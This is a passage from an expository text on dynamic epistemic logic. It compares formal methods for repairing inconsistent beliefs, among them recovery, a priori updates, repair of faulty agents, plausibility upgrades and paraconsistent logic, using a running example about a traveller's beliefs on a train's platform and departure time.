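[φʳ]Bψ ↔ B[φʳ]ψ ∧ K(φ → [φʳ]ψ).

The part with B covers the worlds she already considered possible, and the part with K covers the worlds that are brought back. If ψ is a plain fact, she believes it after recovery only if she believed it before and her background knowledge includes φ → ψ.

Once she considers φ possible again, a cautious listener accepts the announcement of φ. This gives Li and van Eijck's main theorem, for every φ without belief operators:

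¬K¬φ → [φʳ][φᶜ]Bφ.

If φ is true somewhere in the cell, recovery followed by a cautious update makes her believe φ. This condition holds whenever φ is true at the actual world, so a true correction about a plain fact always succeeds. It succeeds even after she has accepted a lie to the contrary, because neither operation changes the cells.

For Ann the two steps go as follows.

| Step | Worlds she considers possible | What she believes |
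|---|---|---|
| Before | pq | p and q |
| After recovery for ¬p | pq, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | nothing definite about the platform or the time |
| After the announcement of ¬p | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | ¬p |

Her beliefs are now consistent and she is right about the platform, but she no longer expects the train at noon. The rule brings back every ¬p-world in her cell, including the ¬p¬q-world, so she stops believing q. The axiom gives the same result, since she could keep believing q only if her background knowledge included ¬p → q.

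The same loss occurs in general. After both steps, the worlds she considers possible are exactly the φ-worlds in her cell, so she believes a plain fact ψ if and only if K(φ → ψ). She loses every other belief, even those unrelated to φ. In AGM theory, giving up a belief by admitting every world where it is false is called full meet contraction, and theorists usually reject it as too drastic.

An unnecessary recovery can also make an agent lose true beliefs. Suppose Ann is wrong about the time too, and has come to believe ¬p by the two steps. She now considers ¬q possible, so a simple announcement of ¬q leaves her with both true beliefs. But if the speaker performs a recovery for ¬q first as a precaution, the world p¬q returns, and she ends up believing ¬q with no opinion about the platform. A traveller who was never mistaken can lose beliefs in the same way. If Bob shares Ann's cell and correctly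 believes ¬p and q, the recovery meant for her makes him stop believing q.

The outcome depends on worlds Ann does not consider possible, as it does with the arrows that Son and colleagues add. The earlier variant of her model, where she is right about the time whatever it is, has two cells. Only the world ¬pq comes back as a possibility, so she still believes q.

### Who can use the two steps, and who should resist them

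The theorem does not extend to all beliefs about beliefs. Li and van Eijck's counterexample is B⁻⊥, which is true at the worlds to which none of the agent's arrows lead. To her it means "you have ruled out the way things really are". An arrow leads to every world she considers possible, so the sentence is false at all of them and she can never consistently believe it. If Ann hears this true sentence, recovery for it adds arrows to the three worlds she had excluded. The sentence is then false everywhere, so she ignores the announcement that follows. She ends up with no opinion about the train, which is sensible, but she does not believe what she heard.

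Liars can use the same two steps, because the theorem requires only that φ be true somewhere in the cell. A cautious listener who rightly believes q ignores anyone who simply says ¬q, but she comes to believe ¬q if the speaker first says there is no evidence against it and then asserts it. Li and van Eijck compare this to cults that call science "just another religion" before preaching their own doctrine.

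They argue that liars even have an advantage, since honest speakers can use the steps only for statements they are convinced of. In their story, a priestess has decided that her tribe should hunt a stag, which requires everyone to take part, and a dishonest elder has told the tribe the opposite. An honest elder can restore the belief that the decision was for the stag. But she cannot announce that the tribe will hunt one, because that is not settled. A tribesman who thinks his people are too disorganised will therefore still bet against it. The dishonest elder can announce that the tribe will not hunt a stag, even though that is not settled either.

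The most serious difficulty is explaining why Ann would accept the recovery. She believes p, so by axiom 4 she also believes that she believes it. To recover, she must accept that, for all she knows, p may be false, which contradicts her belief about her own mind. A cautious agent ignores whatever contradicts her beliefs, so if Ann is cautious, she has a reason to refuse. Li and van Eijck reply that perfect introspection is perhaps too strong an assumption for real life, and that people sometimes lose sight of what they are sure of. They add that recovery usually needs a trusted speaker and some explanation, persuasion or repetition, which their framework leaves out.

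This reply leaves the hardest part of a correction outside the logic. If Ann trusts the speaker enough to reopen the question, she has much the same reason to accept the answer straight away. If she does not, she should do neither.

### Rebuilding one's own model

Cignarale and Kuznets let the agent herself bring back possibilities, but only once her beliefs have become inconsistent. They have in mind self-adaptive and self-organising systems, networks of processes that must correct design mistakes while running because redesigning the whole system costs too much. A process that should do one thing if φ is true and another if it is false would have to do both if it believed everything. They therefore treat the loss of all arrows as a reason for the process to re-examine its a priori beliefs, the assumptions it started with rather than what it learned during the run.

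An a priori belief update has four parts:

- a trial model, the agent's new picture of how things stand;
- a group of worlds in the trial model, which she will now consider possible;
- a backup model, her picture of how the other agents see things;
- a correspondence, which matches some trial worlds with backup worlds where the same basic facts hold.

The update gives her arrows from the actual world to the chosen group of worlds, and between all worlds in that group. From those worlds, the other agents' arrows lead into the backup model, following the correspondence. The change is private and leaves the facts at the actual world and the other agents' beliefs there unchanged. Her beliefs are consistent again.

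The puzzle about consecutive numbers shows how this works. In it, a has 1 and counts from 1, while b has 2 and counts from 0. If we write each world as a pair with a's number first, b considered (1,2) and (3,2) possible. a's announcement that he knows her number removed both.

To model the guess that a counts from 1, b keeps her old picture as the trial model, with (1,2) and (3,2) as the possible worlds, and takes the numbers from 1 upwards as the backup model. At (1,2), a would have hesitated between (1,0) and (1,2), but (1,0) has no counterpart in the backup model, so he is sure that she has 2. At (3,2), he still hesitates between her having 2 and her having 4.

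Agent b's beliefs are now consistent, but she does not yet know his number. She then applies his announcement again, but only to her own part of the model. This removes (3,2), so she correctly believes that he has 1. Like Ann in the two-step recovery, she first regains possibilities and then learns from the announcement.

### Why nothing determines the new model

Agent b could have made a different guess. Her original picture rested on many assumptions, including that both agents understood the rules, that a reasons perfectly and that they share a definition of natural numbers. Agent a's announcement conflicts with these assumptions taken together but does not show which of them is false. Cignarale and Kuznets connect this to the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which holds that a failed prediction counts against a group of hypotheses together, never against one alone.

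An agent can discover that some guesses are wrong. For example, if b supposes that a also counts negative numbers, the pair (1,0) stays in the backup model. A player with 1 would still hesitate, so the announcement contradicts b again and she has to try another guess.

Some mistakes go unnoticed. Three children play the muddy children game every day and have come to assume that at least two of them are always muddy. One day all three are clean. Each sees two clean foreheads, so her beliefs are inconsistent before anyone speaks. She weakens her assumption to "at least one" but supposes that the other two still hold the old one. She concludes that she is the only muddy child, and she expects each of the others to think herself muddy, for a different reason. When their father asks who knows whether she is muddy, all three step forward, as each expected. Nobody discovers her mistake, and each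 now thinks that the other two have inconsistent beliefs.

Cignarale and Kuznets offer heuristics for the search. An agent can try combinations of ready-made models, or replace an assumption that failed with a weaker one and exclude the cases already tried. If a factual announcement caused the problem, it should be true in at least one of the new possible worlds. But they give no axioms, and doubt that any are available, because there are uncountably many ways the new model could turn out and only countably many formulas to describe them.

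The heuristic about announcements requires Ann to bring back at least one world where ¬p is true. She may choose ¬pq, ¬p¬q or both, the same three outcomes the AGM postulates left open. Her choice is a guess, and it determines whether she still expects her train at noon.

Ann also cannot tell from her beliefs when to rebuild. After the loudspeaker's announcement, she believes everything, including both that her beliefs are inconsistent and that they are consistent. A program using this method would have to inspect her arrows directly.

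### Corrections that a designer makes from outside

Cignarale (2025), in *On A priori Belief Updates in the Epistemic Analysis of Distributed Systems*, compares this method with one in which the system's designer works out an update and restarts the system with the new model. Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026), in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, give a procedure for working out the update. The designer states which beliefs the agents should have, and the procedure builds an event model that produces them. It keeps every agent's beliefs consistent whenever an update that produces the stated beliefs can do so, and it doesn't change beliefs unrelated to the goal.

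In one example, three brothers are preparing for an exam question whose answer is either p or ¬p, and it is common belief that none of them knows which. Loki lies to Balder that Thor has boasted of knowing that the answer is p. Balder pretends not to believe this, but privately concludes that both his brothers think it is p, while he stays undecided. An ordinary private message that both brothers believe p would make Balder's beliefs inconsistent, because he was sure that neither had an opinion.

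The procedure avoids this by creating a separate event for each nested belief in the goal. Balder's arrows lead to copies of both worlds, and Thor's arrows from those copies lead only to worlds where p is true. No event has a precondition about beliefs, so Balder's old view of his brothers cannot conflict with the new one.

The same method would have helped Carol, whose beliefs became inconsistent when she heard that Dan believed the coin showed heads. If the goal is "Carol believes that Dan believes heads", she acquires this belief, her beliefs remain consistent, and she is still unsure about the coin.

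The procedure does not help Ann. Schlögl and colleagues prove that making an agent believe a plain fact makes her beliefs inconsistent exactly when she had already ruled that fact out. Their events copy and delete worlds, like those of Baltag, Moss and Solecki, so they never add a kind of world she had ruled out. The designer also cannot start by making Ann doubt p, because the procedure accepts only goals that add beliefs. Schlögl and colleagues leave goals such as "Ann does not believe p" to future work, because these may create ignorance that conflicts with earlier beliefs.

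### Repairing a faulty agent

Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems*, do allow a designer to restore lost arrows. They model systems in which engineers detect faulty components, repair them and return them to service. An agent is either correct or faulty at each world, and it has two sets of arrows. Its knowledge arrows form an equivalence relation, as in S5. Its "hope" arrows are the knowledge arrows between worlds where it is correct, so an agent without hope arrows at a world is faulty there. Belief comes from knowledge:

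Bφ = K(correct → φ).

An agent believes whatever is true in every world that it cannot rule out and in which it is working properly. By this definition, an agent believes everything (B⊥) exactly when it knows that it is faulty (K(faulty)), and its knowledge remains consistent. This removes the problem with the trigger, because the agent can recognise its condition from what it knows. In the worst kind of failure, where faulty agents may have false memories and perceptions, an agent can never know that it is working properly, but it can sometimes know that it is faulty.

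The repair operation assigns each agent a formula χ. After the update, the agent is correct at exactly the worlds where χ was true. The old hope arrows go, and new ones connect the χ-worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Writing [χ] for this update with one agent, it follows that

[χ]Bψ ↔ K(χ → [χ]ψ).

The agent's old beliefs no longer matter, unless the designer mentions them in χ. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues discuss several choices:

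- "Correct, or it knows it is faulty" lets an agent repair itself, and the designer can attach a further condition to the self-repair.
- "It knows it is faulty", on its own, is a fail-safe rule. It repairs such an agent but deliberately disables any agent that considers it possible that it is correct.
- "Correct, or at least f + 1 agents believe it is faulty" relies on diagnosis by others. If no more than f agents are faulty, at least one of those f + 1 is correct, and so its diagnosis is true.

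Ann fits into this logic if her knowledge arrows connect all four worlds and she is correct only at pq. She then has the same beliefs as before. The formula "correct, or ¬p" makes her correct at pq, ¬pq and ¬p¬q, as Li and van Eijck's recovery does. If she has already accepted ¬p and believes everything, she knows that she is faulty. Self-repair on condition that ¬p then restores both ¬p-worlds at once, and she believes ¬p with no opinion about noon. With the condition ¬p ∧ q, it restores only ¬pq, and she still believes q.

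The logic is meant to let designers check whether a repair rule has the intended effects before anyone builds it, but it does not choose between these formulas. Becoming correct also does not fix errors in an agent's own records, such as a note that it carried out a step it never took. The logic handles these errors separately by changing facts.

### How the repairs score

| Test | Recovery, then announcement | Rebuilding her own model | Consistent update synthesis | Repair |
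|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stays consistent. | Passes | Fails at first, then recovers if her guess fits | Fails | Passes if the designer acts before she loses her arrows; otherwise she recovers |
| She accepts the correction. | Passes | Passes if her guess fits | Believes ¬p, but also p | Passes if the formula implies ¬p |
| She keeps unrelated beliefs, such as q. | Fails | Depends on her guess | Believes q, but also ¬q | Depends on the formula |
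| She can be corrected again. | Passes, but a needless recovery erases earlier corrections | Passes | Fails | Passes |

In the harder version of the last test, the announcement of ¬p was a mistake, and Ann must be able to believe p again. Applying recovery for p and then announcing p does this, because the p-worlds are still in her cell. She does not regain her belief in q, because the p¬q-world becomes possible for her again too.

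Ann's model doesn't specify which ¬p-worlds she should take seriously once pq is gone, so she keeps q only when a guess or a designer's formula supplies that information. Cignarale and Kuznets accept that a plausibility ranking could supply some of it, but they object that the initial model would then have to contain, in a fixed order, every revision the agent might ever consider. That may suit traditional distributed systems, but it leaves little room for agents that have to adapt on their own.

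## Ranking possibilities by plausibility

A plausibility ranking specifies in advance which possibilities an agent will consider most plausible if a correction contradicts her beliefs. The worlds that Ann does not take seriously stay in her model, ranked below the one she believes is actual. If a correction eliminates that world, she comes to believe that the next most plausible remaining world is actual.

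Several logicians developed this idea in the 2000s. *Prolegomena to dynamic logic for belief revision* (van Ditmarsch 2005) presents models built from agents' preferences and five ways of revising beliefs in them. The reduction axioms below come from *Dynamic logic for belief revision* (van Benthem 2007). Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets added private events in *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*, edited by Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008).

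### Knowledge and belief in one model

Van Benthem gives the example of a passenger who believes that the train will get home on time. Strictly speaking, the passenger does not know that it won't fly off the tracks, but finds this much less plausible than an ordinary journey. A plausibility model represents both attitudes. Like a Kripke model, it has a set of worlds and a valuation. It also has, for each agent:

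- an equivalence relation, as in S5, which divides the worlds into knowledge cells. The agent cannot rule out any world in the cell she is in.
- a ranking of the worlds in each cell. It may contain ties, but it compares any two worlds in the cell, and every non-empty set of them has at least one top-ranked member.

We write w > v if w is more plausible than v, and w ~ v if they are equally plausible. The truth clauses are:

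- Kφ ("she knows φ") is true at w when φ is true at every world in w's cell.
- Bφ is true at w when φ is true at the top-ranked worlds of the cell.
- B^ψφ ("she believes φ conditional on ψ") is true at w when φ is true at the top-ranked ψ-worlds of the cell, meaning the most plausible of the worlds where ψ is true.

Plain belief is belief conditional on a logical truth. It obeys KD45 because every cell contains at least one top-ranked world, and the top-ranked worlds are the same for every world in the cell. Knowledge obeys S5.

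Ann's four worlds form one cell, with pq alone at the top, so she believes p and q but knows neither. If we draw an arrow from every world to pq, we get the same Kripke model for her as before. Thirteen rankings put pq alone at the top, and all of them give this model. They differ only in Ann's conditional beliefs.

### Why true announcements no longer leave her inconsistent

A truthful announcement of ψ still deletes the worlds where ψ is false. It does not change the ranking of the others, so the top-ranked worlds afterwards are those that were previously the top-ranked ψ-worlds. The reduction axiom for belief becomes

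[ψ!]Bφ ↔ (ψ → B^ψ[ψ!]φ).

The old axiom had B instead of B^ψ. It made Ann's beliefs after the announcement of ¬p depend on pq, where nobody could truthfully announce ¬p and every statement about the result was true by default. The new axiom makes them depend on the best worlds where ¬p is true. It allows us to calculate when an announcement produces inconsistent beliefs:

1. [ψ!]B⊥ ↔ (ψ → B^ψ[ψ!]⊥), by the new axiom.
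2. [ψ!]B⊥ ↔ (ψ → B^ψ¬ψ), because [ψ!]⊥ is equivalent to ¬ψ.
3. B^ψ¬ψ ↔ K¬ψ, because ¬ψ can hold at all the top-ranked ψ-worlds only if the cell has no ψ-worlds.
4. [ψ!]B⊥ ↔ (ψ → K¬ψ), from lines 2 and 3.
5. [ψ!]B⊥ ↔ ¬ψ, because K¬ψ implies ¬ψ.

So [ψ!]B⊥ is true only vacuously, at worlds where ψ is false. The actual world always lies in the agent's cell, and a true announcement never deletes it, so the cell still has at least one world and therefore a top-ranked one. True announcements could not make S5 agents believe everything either, but this result also covers an agent with false beliefs, because she believes more than she knows.

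The closure problem disappears too. If we delete worlds from a ranked cell, the rest still form a ranked cell, so updating a plausibility model with an announcement gives another plausibility model. We can now keep both axiom D and necessitation. Deriving from them that every belief is true required the law Bφ → [¬φ!]B⊥, which no longer holds.

Because the new axiom introduces conditional beliefs, rewriting formulas without announcements requires an axiom for those as well:

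[ψ!]B^χφ ↔ (ψ → B^(ψ ∧ [ψ!]χ)[ψ!]φ).

The best χ-worlds after the announcement are the best of the worlds where ψ was true before it and χ is true after it. This axiom also determines how the agent responds to further announcements, while the original AGM theory places few constraints on those responses.

### Two rankings for Ann

Suppose Ann has read the time on her ticket and remembers the platform from last week. She is surer of the time, so if she were wrong about one of them, she would expect it to be the platform. Now suppose instead that a friend told her "platform 1 at noon". If she learned that he was wrong about the platform, she would think he had mixed up two trains and was wrong about the time too.

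| | Ticket ranking | Friend ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Before | pq > ¬pq > p¬q > ¬p¬q | pq > ¬p¬q > ¬pq ~ p¬q |
| After the announcement of ¬p | ¬pq > ¬p¬q | ¬p¬q > ¬pq |
| Ann then believes | ¬p and q | ¬p and ¬q |

In both cases Ann's beliefs stay consistent and she accepts the correction. With the ticket ranking, she goes to another platform at noon and catches her train. With the friend ranking, she gives up a true belief about the time and adopts a false one, even though the loudspeaker announcement was true. She can still recover, because a further announcement of q would leave ¬pq as the only possibility.

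Van Benthem and Smets describe such cases as misleading with the truth. In their example, an agent has a true belief, but the world she finds most plausible is not the actual one. A true announcement eliminates that world, and in the next most plausible world her belief is false.

Of the thirteen rankings that fit Ann's Kripke model, five let her keep believing q, five make her believe ¬q, and three leave her with no opinion about q. The AGM postulates allow the same three outcomes.

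Baltag and Smets's concept of safe belief distinguishes the two Anns. An agent safely believes φ if φ is true at the actual world and at every world in her cell that is at least as plausible. They show that these are the beliefs she would keep whatever truth she learned. The actual world is ¬pq. In the ticket ranking, only pq is more plausible, and q is true in both worlds, so Ann's belief in q is safe. In the friend ranking, ¬p¬q is also more plausible than the actual world, and q is false there, so her belief is not safe.

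Ann cannot tell by introspection which of these situations she is in. Believing φ is equivalent to believing that one safely believes φ, so all her beliefs seem safe to her.

### Telling Ann that she is wrong

If a stranger tells Ann, "You think it leaves from platform 1, but it doesn't", the stranger announces Wp, that is, Bp ∧ ¬p. In a Kripke model, Ann then believes everything, including p, so she is still wrong about p.

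In a plausibility model, Bp is true at all four of Ann's worlds, because it depends only on the most plausible worlds in the cell. Announcing Wp therefore deletes the two p-worlds, just as announcing ¬p does. With the ticket ranking, Ann now believes ¬p and q. She is no longer wrong about p, so Wp has become false, and she correctly believes that it is false.

This violates Success, the AGM postulate that an agent believes what she has just accepted. The violation counts against the postulate more than the logic, since a person who believed Wp after the stranger's remark would have misunderstood the remark.

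A version of Success does hold for conditional belief. B^ψψ is valid for every ψ, including Wp, because conditional belief is about the situation before the announcement. Ann accepts that she *was* wrong about the platform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this static belief change and compares it to a person learning something about her past self from a photograph. In the new belief axiom, the formula [ψ!]φ accounts for the change from what was true before the announcement to what is true after it.

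### Hard and soft information

Van Benthem calls information hard if it changes what an agent knows, and soft if it changes only her beliefs. Seeing the ace of spades played is hard information, because it rules out that anyone still holds it. An opponent's smile is soft information, because it makes it more likely that she has a trump but doesn't rule out that she has none.

The announcements so far have been hard, which was safe because they were true. Suppose the train leaves from platform 1 at noon, but the loudspeaker wrongly announces ¬p. An update that deletes worlds cannot represent this, because it would delete the actual world. The update that deletes arrows leaves Ann with only the possibilities ¬pq and ¬p¬q, neither of which is the actual world. When a correction then announces p, no possibilities remain, and she believes everything.

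Write [ψ] for hard information that may be false. Then

[ψ]B⊥ ↔ K¬ψ.

In Kripke models, an announcement that may be false makes an agent inconsistent exactly when she *believes* its negation. In plausibility models, it does so exactly when she *knows* its negation. Baltag and Smets use the same fact to characterise knowledge: an agent knows φ exactly when, conditional on ¬φ, she believes a contradiction. A true announcement cannot make her inconsistent, because everything she knows is true, but a false announcement from a source she trusts completely still can.

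The remedy is to treat information from fallible sources as soft. A soft update, or upgrade, re-ranks the worlds in each cell and deletes nothing. There are many ways to do this, of which the two best known are:

- Lexicographic upgrade, ⇑ψ, moves all the ψ-worlds above all the ¬ψ-worlds. Within each group, the old order stays.
- Conservative upgrade, ↑ψ, moves only the top-ranked ψ-worlds to the top. The order of all the other worlds stays.

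Lexicographic upgrade ranks every world where the announcement is true above every world where it is false. Van Benthem compares this to a social revolution in which a whole underclass becomes the upper class. Conservative upgrade moves only the most plausible worlds where the announcement is true to the top, which he compares to co-opting the leaders of the underclass. Bolander and Grosinger's robot also relies on an update that re-ranks worlds without deleting any.

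Both upgrades can take place whether ψ is true or false, so the axiom for facts is simply [⇑ψ]p ↔ p. For lexicographic upgrade, the axiom for belief is

[⇑ψ]Bφ ↔ (¬K¬ψ ∧ B^ψ[⇑ψ]φ) ∨ (K¬ψ ∧ B[⇑ψ]φ).

If the agent cannot rule ψ out, she adopts the beliefs she had conditional on ψ. If she knows ψ is false, the cell has no ψ-worlds to move, so the ranking stays the same and she in effect ignores the message. Either way she still has a top-ranked world, so no upgrade can make her beliefs inconsistent.

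Van Benthem suggests that the agent's response, rather than the signal, may be what makes information soft. The same loudspeaker announcement could be hard information for a traveller who trusts it absolutely and soft information for one who has heard mistaken announcements before.

### A second correction

When Ann first hears ¬p, all three updates give her the same beliefs about the train. They order the worlds below the top differently, which matters when she hears something else. The table starts from the ticket ranking. The "Not noon" column covers the case where Ann was wrong about both the platform and the time, and the last column covers the case where the announcement of ¬p was the mistake.

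| Update | After "not platform 1" | Then "not noon" | Or then "platform 1 after all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | ¬pq > ¬p¬q | ¬p¬q | no worlds left |
| Lexicographic | ¬pq > ¬p¬q > pq > p¬q | ¬p¬q > p¬q > ¬pq > pq | pq > p¬q > ¬pq > ¬p¬q |
| Conservative | ¬pq > pq > p¬q > ¬p¬q | p¬q > ¬pq > pq > ¬p¬q | pq > ¬pq > p¬q > ¬p¬q |

Hard updates work well for two true corrections but cannot undo a mistake. Lexicographic upgrades leave Ann with the right beliefs in both cases.

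With conservative upgrades, she recovers from the mistaken announcement but mishandles the two true ones. After hearing that the train does not leave from platform 1 and then that it does not leave at noon, she believes that it leaves from platform 1 at some other time. The second announcement makes her drop what she learned from the first, although the two are compatible.

The axioms for conditional belief explain the difference. They are simplest when φ, χ and ψ are all plain facts. After a lexicographic upgrade with ψ, the agent believes φ conditional on χ if:

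- she believed φ conditional on ψ ∧ χ, provided that she could not rule out ψ ∧ χ;
- she believed φ conditional on χ alone, if she knew that ψ ∧ χ was false.

After a conservative upgrade, the test for choosing between these is stricter. Ann uses ψ ∧ χ only if she did not already believe ¬χ conditional on ψ. With ¬p as ψ and ¬q as χ, she believed q conditional on ¬p, so the upgrade leaves her beliefs conditional on ¬q unchanged. Her most plausible ¬q-world was p¬q, so when ¬q is announced she comes to believe that p¬q is the actual world.

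This example contradicts van Benthem's claim that two successive conservative upgrades with compatible facts lead to the same beliefs as one upgrade with their conjunction. A single upgrade with ¬p ∧ ¬q would have made Ann believe both ¬p and ¬q. The claim is true of lexicographic upgrade.

### Events that some people miss

In Aucher's example, Carol was unsure about the coin and did not notice Dan looking at it, so the announcement that he believed heads made her beliefs inconsistent. Baltag and Smets handle such cases by ranking events as well as worlds. Each event still has a precondition, and the new worlds are still pairs (w, e) where e could happen at w. If an agent cannot tell w from v, or e from f, she ranks the pairs by this rule:

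The pair (w, e) is at least as plausible as (v, f) exactly when event e is more plausible than event f, or the two events are equally plausible and world w is at least as plausible as world v.

The new ranking compares events first and uses the old ranking of worlds only when the events are equally plausible. Lexicographic upgrade with ψ is a special case with two events, one for ψ and a less plausible one for ¬ψ.

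When Dan looks at the coin, Carol considers three events possible: he sees heads, he sees tails, or nothing happens. She finds the last most plausible, so she still believes that Dan is unsure. But the two worlds where he has looked remain in her cell, ranked lowest. If someone then announces that Dan believes heads, the only world left is the one where he looked and saw heads, so Carol concludes that the coin shows heads and that Dan looked.

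Ranked events do not prevent true statements from misleading her. In a variant by Baltag and Smets, the agent in Carol's position starts with the correct belief that the coin shows heads. Her ranking after the secret look is then:

1. Dan has not looked, and the coin shows heads.
2. Dan has not looked, and it shows tails.
3. Dan has looked, and it shows heads.
4. Dan has looked, and it shows tails.

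The third world is the actual one. Someone tells her truthfully, "If the coin shows heads, Dan knows that it does." This eliminates only the world at the top of her ranking, so she comes to believe, falsely, that the coin shows tails.

### Where the ranking comes from

The main objection to this approach is that the modeller has to supply the ranking. Ann's Kripke model is compatible with thirteen rankings, and whether she keeps q depends on which one the modeller chooses.

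Baltag and Smets interpret the ranking as a record of conditional beliefs the agent already has, rather than as a scale of strengths or a set of numbers that someone has to measure. Saying that w is more plausible than v means only that the agent, if told that the actual world is one of the two, would believe it is w. They justify the ranking's formal properties in the same way. For example, they describe transitivity as a consistency requirement on a rational agent's conditional beliefs.

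On this view, Ann's Kripke model was missing part of what she believed, and the modeller could find it out by asking her.

The reply is convincing when the agent has such conditional beliefs, but it does not help when the surprise is something she has never considered. In the puzzle about consecutive numbers, b could revise correctly if her initial cell contained worlds where a counts from 1, ranked as less plausible than the others. If she had never thought that a might have learned a different definition, the modeller would have to add those worlds for her. Cignarale and Kuznets's objection that the initial model must already contain every possible revision therefore still stands. Van Benthem himself says it is a feature of the method that the present state already contains the future ones.

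A related drawback is that Ann is no longer quite the same agent. The original Kripke model did not distinguish firm belief from certainty, so we could read her as having ruled out every world except pq. Now she has ruled out nothing about the train. The repair works only for beliefs that an agent holds without claiming to know them, and the modeller has to decide which beliefs these are.

### Undoing a revision

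If Ann hears ¬p and then p, one might expect her to return to the state she started in. Logicians call a revision operation revocable if

φ → [∗ψ][∗¬ψ]φ

is valid for all φ and ψ, where ∗ψ is revision with ψ. Whatever was true before the two revisions must be true again after them, including statements about beliefs. The *Prolegomena* by van Ditmarsch describes revocable revision as natural in models with preferences. For a belief about a plain fact, this is right: an agent who believes ¬p, hears p and then hears ¬p can believe ¬p again. For the whole state of an agent's mind, however, and especially for beliefs about beliefs, undoing is almost never possible.

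The table above contains an example. After lexicographic upgrades with ¬p and then p, Ann believes p and q, as she did at first, but the two middle worlds of her ranking have swapped places. If she now hears "it does not leave from platform 1 at noon", she will conclude that the time is wrong. Originally, she would have concluded that the platform was wrong.

Neither upgrade turns a difference in plausibility into a tie. Suppose Bob starts with no opinion about the platform, so all his worlds are equally plausible. An upgrade with p puts both p-worlds above both ¬p-worlds. No later upgrade can make a p-world and a ¬p-world tie for most plausible, so Bob can change his mind about the platform any number of times but can never again be undecided about it.

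An upgrade can therefore make someone give up a belief without adopting its opposite only if her ranking already contains a suitable tie. The ticket ranking has no ties, so no upgrade can make Ann unsure of the platform, and Belardinelli and Zhang's complaint about the standard framework still applies to her. The models do allow such doubt, however. Raising the best ¬p-worlds to the same rank as the current top worlds would leave her unsure of the platform but still sure of the time. This is a different kind of re-ranking and needs its own axiom.

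With two agents, the loss can be permanent. Let p be the statement that the train leaves from platform 1. Bob has read the departure board and knows ¬p, but he does not know whether Ann believes p or ¬p. In fact she believes ¬p. Someone announces p and then ¬p, and Ann accepts each statement as soft information. She ends up believing ¬p, as she did at first, but she would now believe it whichever belief she had started with, so Bob knows that she does. The two situations he could not tell apart now satisfy the same formulas, and no further announcement can restore his uncertainty.

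This result seems right for people. Bob heard what Ann heard, and he could return to his earlier ignorance only by forgetting it. A modeller who needs to undo an update, for example to retract a message sent in error, would have to record the history of updates and go back a step.

### How the rankings score

| Test | Hard announcement | Lexicographic upgrade | Conservative upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
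| Ann stays consistent. | Passes if every announcement is true | Passes | Passes |
| She accepts the correction. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| She keeps unrelated beliefs, such as q. | Depends on the ranking | Depends on the ranking | Depends on the ranking |
| She can be corrected again. | Passes unless an earlier announcement was false | Passes | Accepts the new correction but may lose the earlier one |

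The entries for acceptance assume that the correction is about a plain fact and that Ann does not claim to know this fact is false. The entries for q are the same because her top-ranked worlds are initially the same ¬p-worlds after all three updates. She still expects the train at noon with the ticket ranking, but not with the friend ranking.

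## Allowing contradictory beliefs that do not spread

The repairs so far all keep classical logic, in which any statement B follows from A and ¬A together. Logicians call this principle explosion, and they call a logic without it paraconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that someone can use such a logic without thinking that any contradiction is true. It gives the example of an author who reasonably believes every claim in her book, and also believes that a book of that length must contain a mistake. Her beliefs contradict each other, but nobody would conclude that she believes everything.

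To avoid believing everything, Ann needs an accessible world that survives the announcement. A paraconsistent logic can supply such a world, where "the train leaves from platform 1" is both true and false. Giving up explosion is not enough by itself, because if Ann has no accessible worlds left, she believes everything whatever the logic.

### A third truth value

*Formal Inconsistency and Evolutionary Databases* (Carnielli, Marcos and de Amo, 2000) introduced a logic called LFI1 for databases that draw on several sources. In its example, one source reports that the novelist Gabriel García Márquez was born in Colombia, and another that he was not born in South America. A traditional database refuses an update that would make it inconsistent, but one based on LFI1 stores the birthplace marked as disputed, and users can still rely on the other entries.

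In LFI1 a sentence is true, false or both. We can say that it *holds* at a world if it is true or both there. The logic also has an operator • for "is inconsistent" and its negation ∘ for "is consistent":

| p | ¬p | p ∧ ¬p | •p | ∘p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | false | true |
| both | both | both | true | false |
| false | true | false | false | true |

If p is both true and false and q is only false, then p and ¬p hold but q does not, so explosion fails. But p, ¬p and ∘p, which marks p as consistent, never hold together, so anything follows from the three of them. LFI1 defines the contradiction ⊥ as their conjunction. Reasoning about sentences marked as consistent is therefore classical.

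The value "both" can mean that the available information conflicts, rather than that a train stands at two platforms. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch illustrate this with a woman who asks her friends whether her eyes are blue. She is sure that some will say yes, but not that all will agree. She therefore considers two worlds possible, one where "my eyes are blue" is true and one where it has the value "both".

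### Ann with a conflicting world in reserve

The truth clauses change very little. The value of Bφ is the lowest value that φ has at any accessible world, with false lowest, both in the middle and true highest. An announcement of φ deletes only the worlds where φ is false and not also true, so a world where p is both true and false survives the announcement of p and the announcement of ¬p.

Let ±pq be a world where p is both true and false and q is true, and suppose that Ann's arrows lead from every world to pq and ±pq. The actual world is still ¬pq. At first she believes p, because p holds at both accessible worlds, but she does not believe ¬p, because ¬p is false at pq. The loudspeaker's announcement of ¬p then deletes pq and leaves her with only ±pq.

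| Statement | Ann believes it before | Ann believes it after |
|---|---|---|
| p: platform 1 | yes | yes |
| ¬p: not platform 1 | no | yes |
| q: noon | yes | yes |
| ¬q: not noon | no | no |
| •p: the information about the platform conflicts | no | yes |

Ann now has contradictory beliefs about the platform, but she does not believe ⊥. She still expects the train at noon, so an observer can predict that she will come to the station on time. She also believes that her information conflicts, which gives her a reason to ask someone. A sequence of contradictory statements, such as a lie followed by the truth, likewise leaves a listener with contradictory beliefs that do not spread, if she starts with a suitable world.

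Ann keeps her belief in q here without any ranking of worlds, because q held at every world she considered possible, including the one that remains after the announcement. The contradiction can still spread if the modeller chooses a different world. If the only remaining world were one where p and q are each both true and false, an announcement about the platform would make Ann believe ¬q as well as q.

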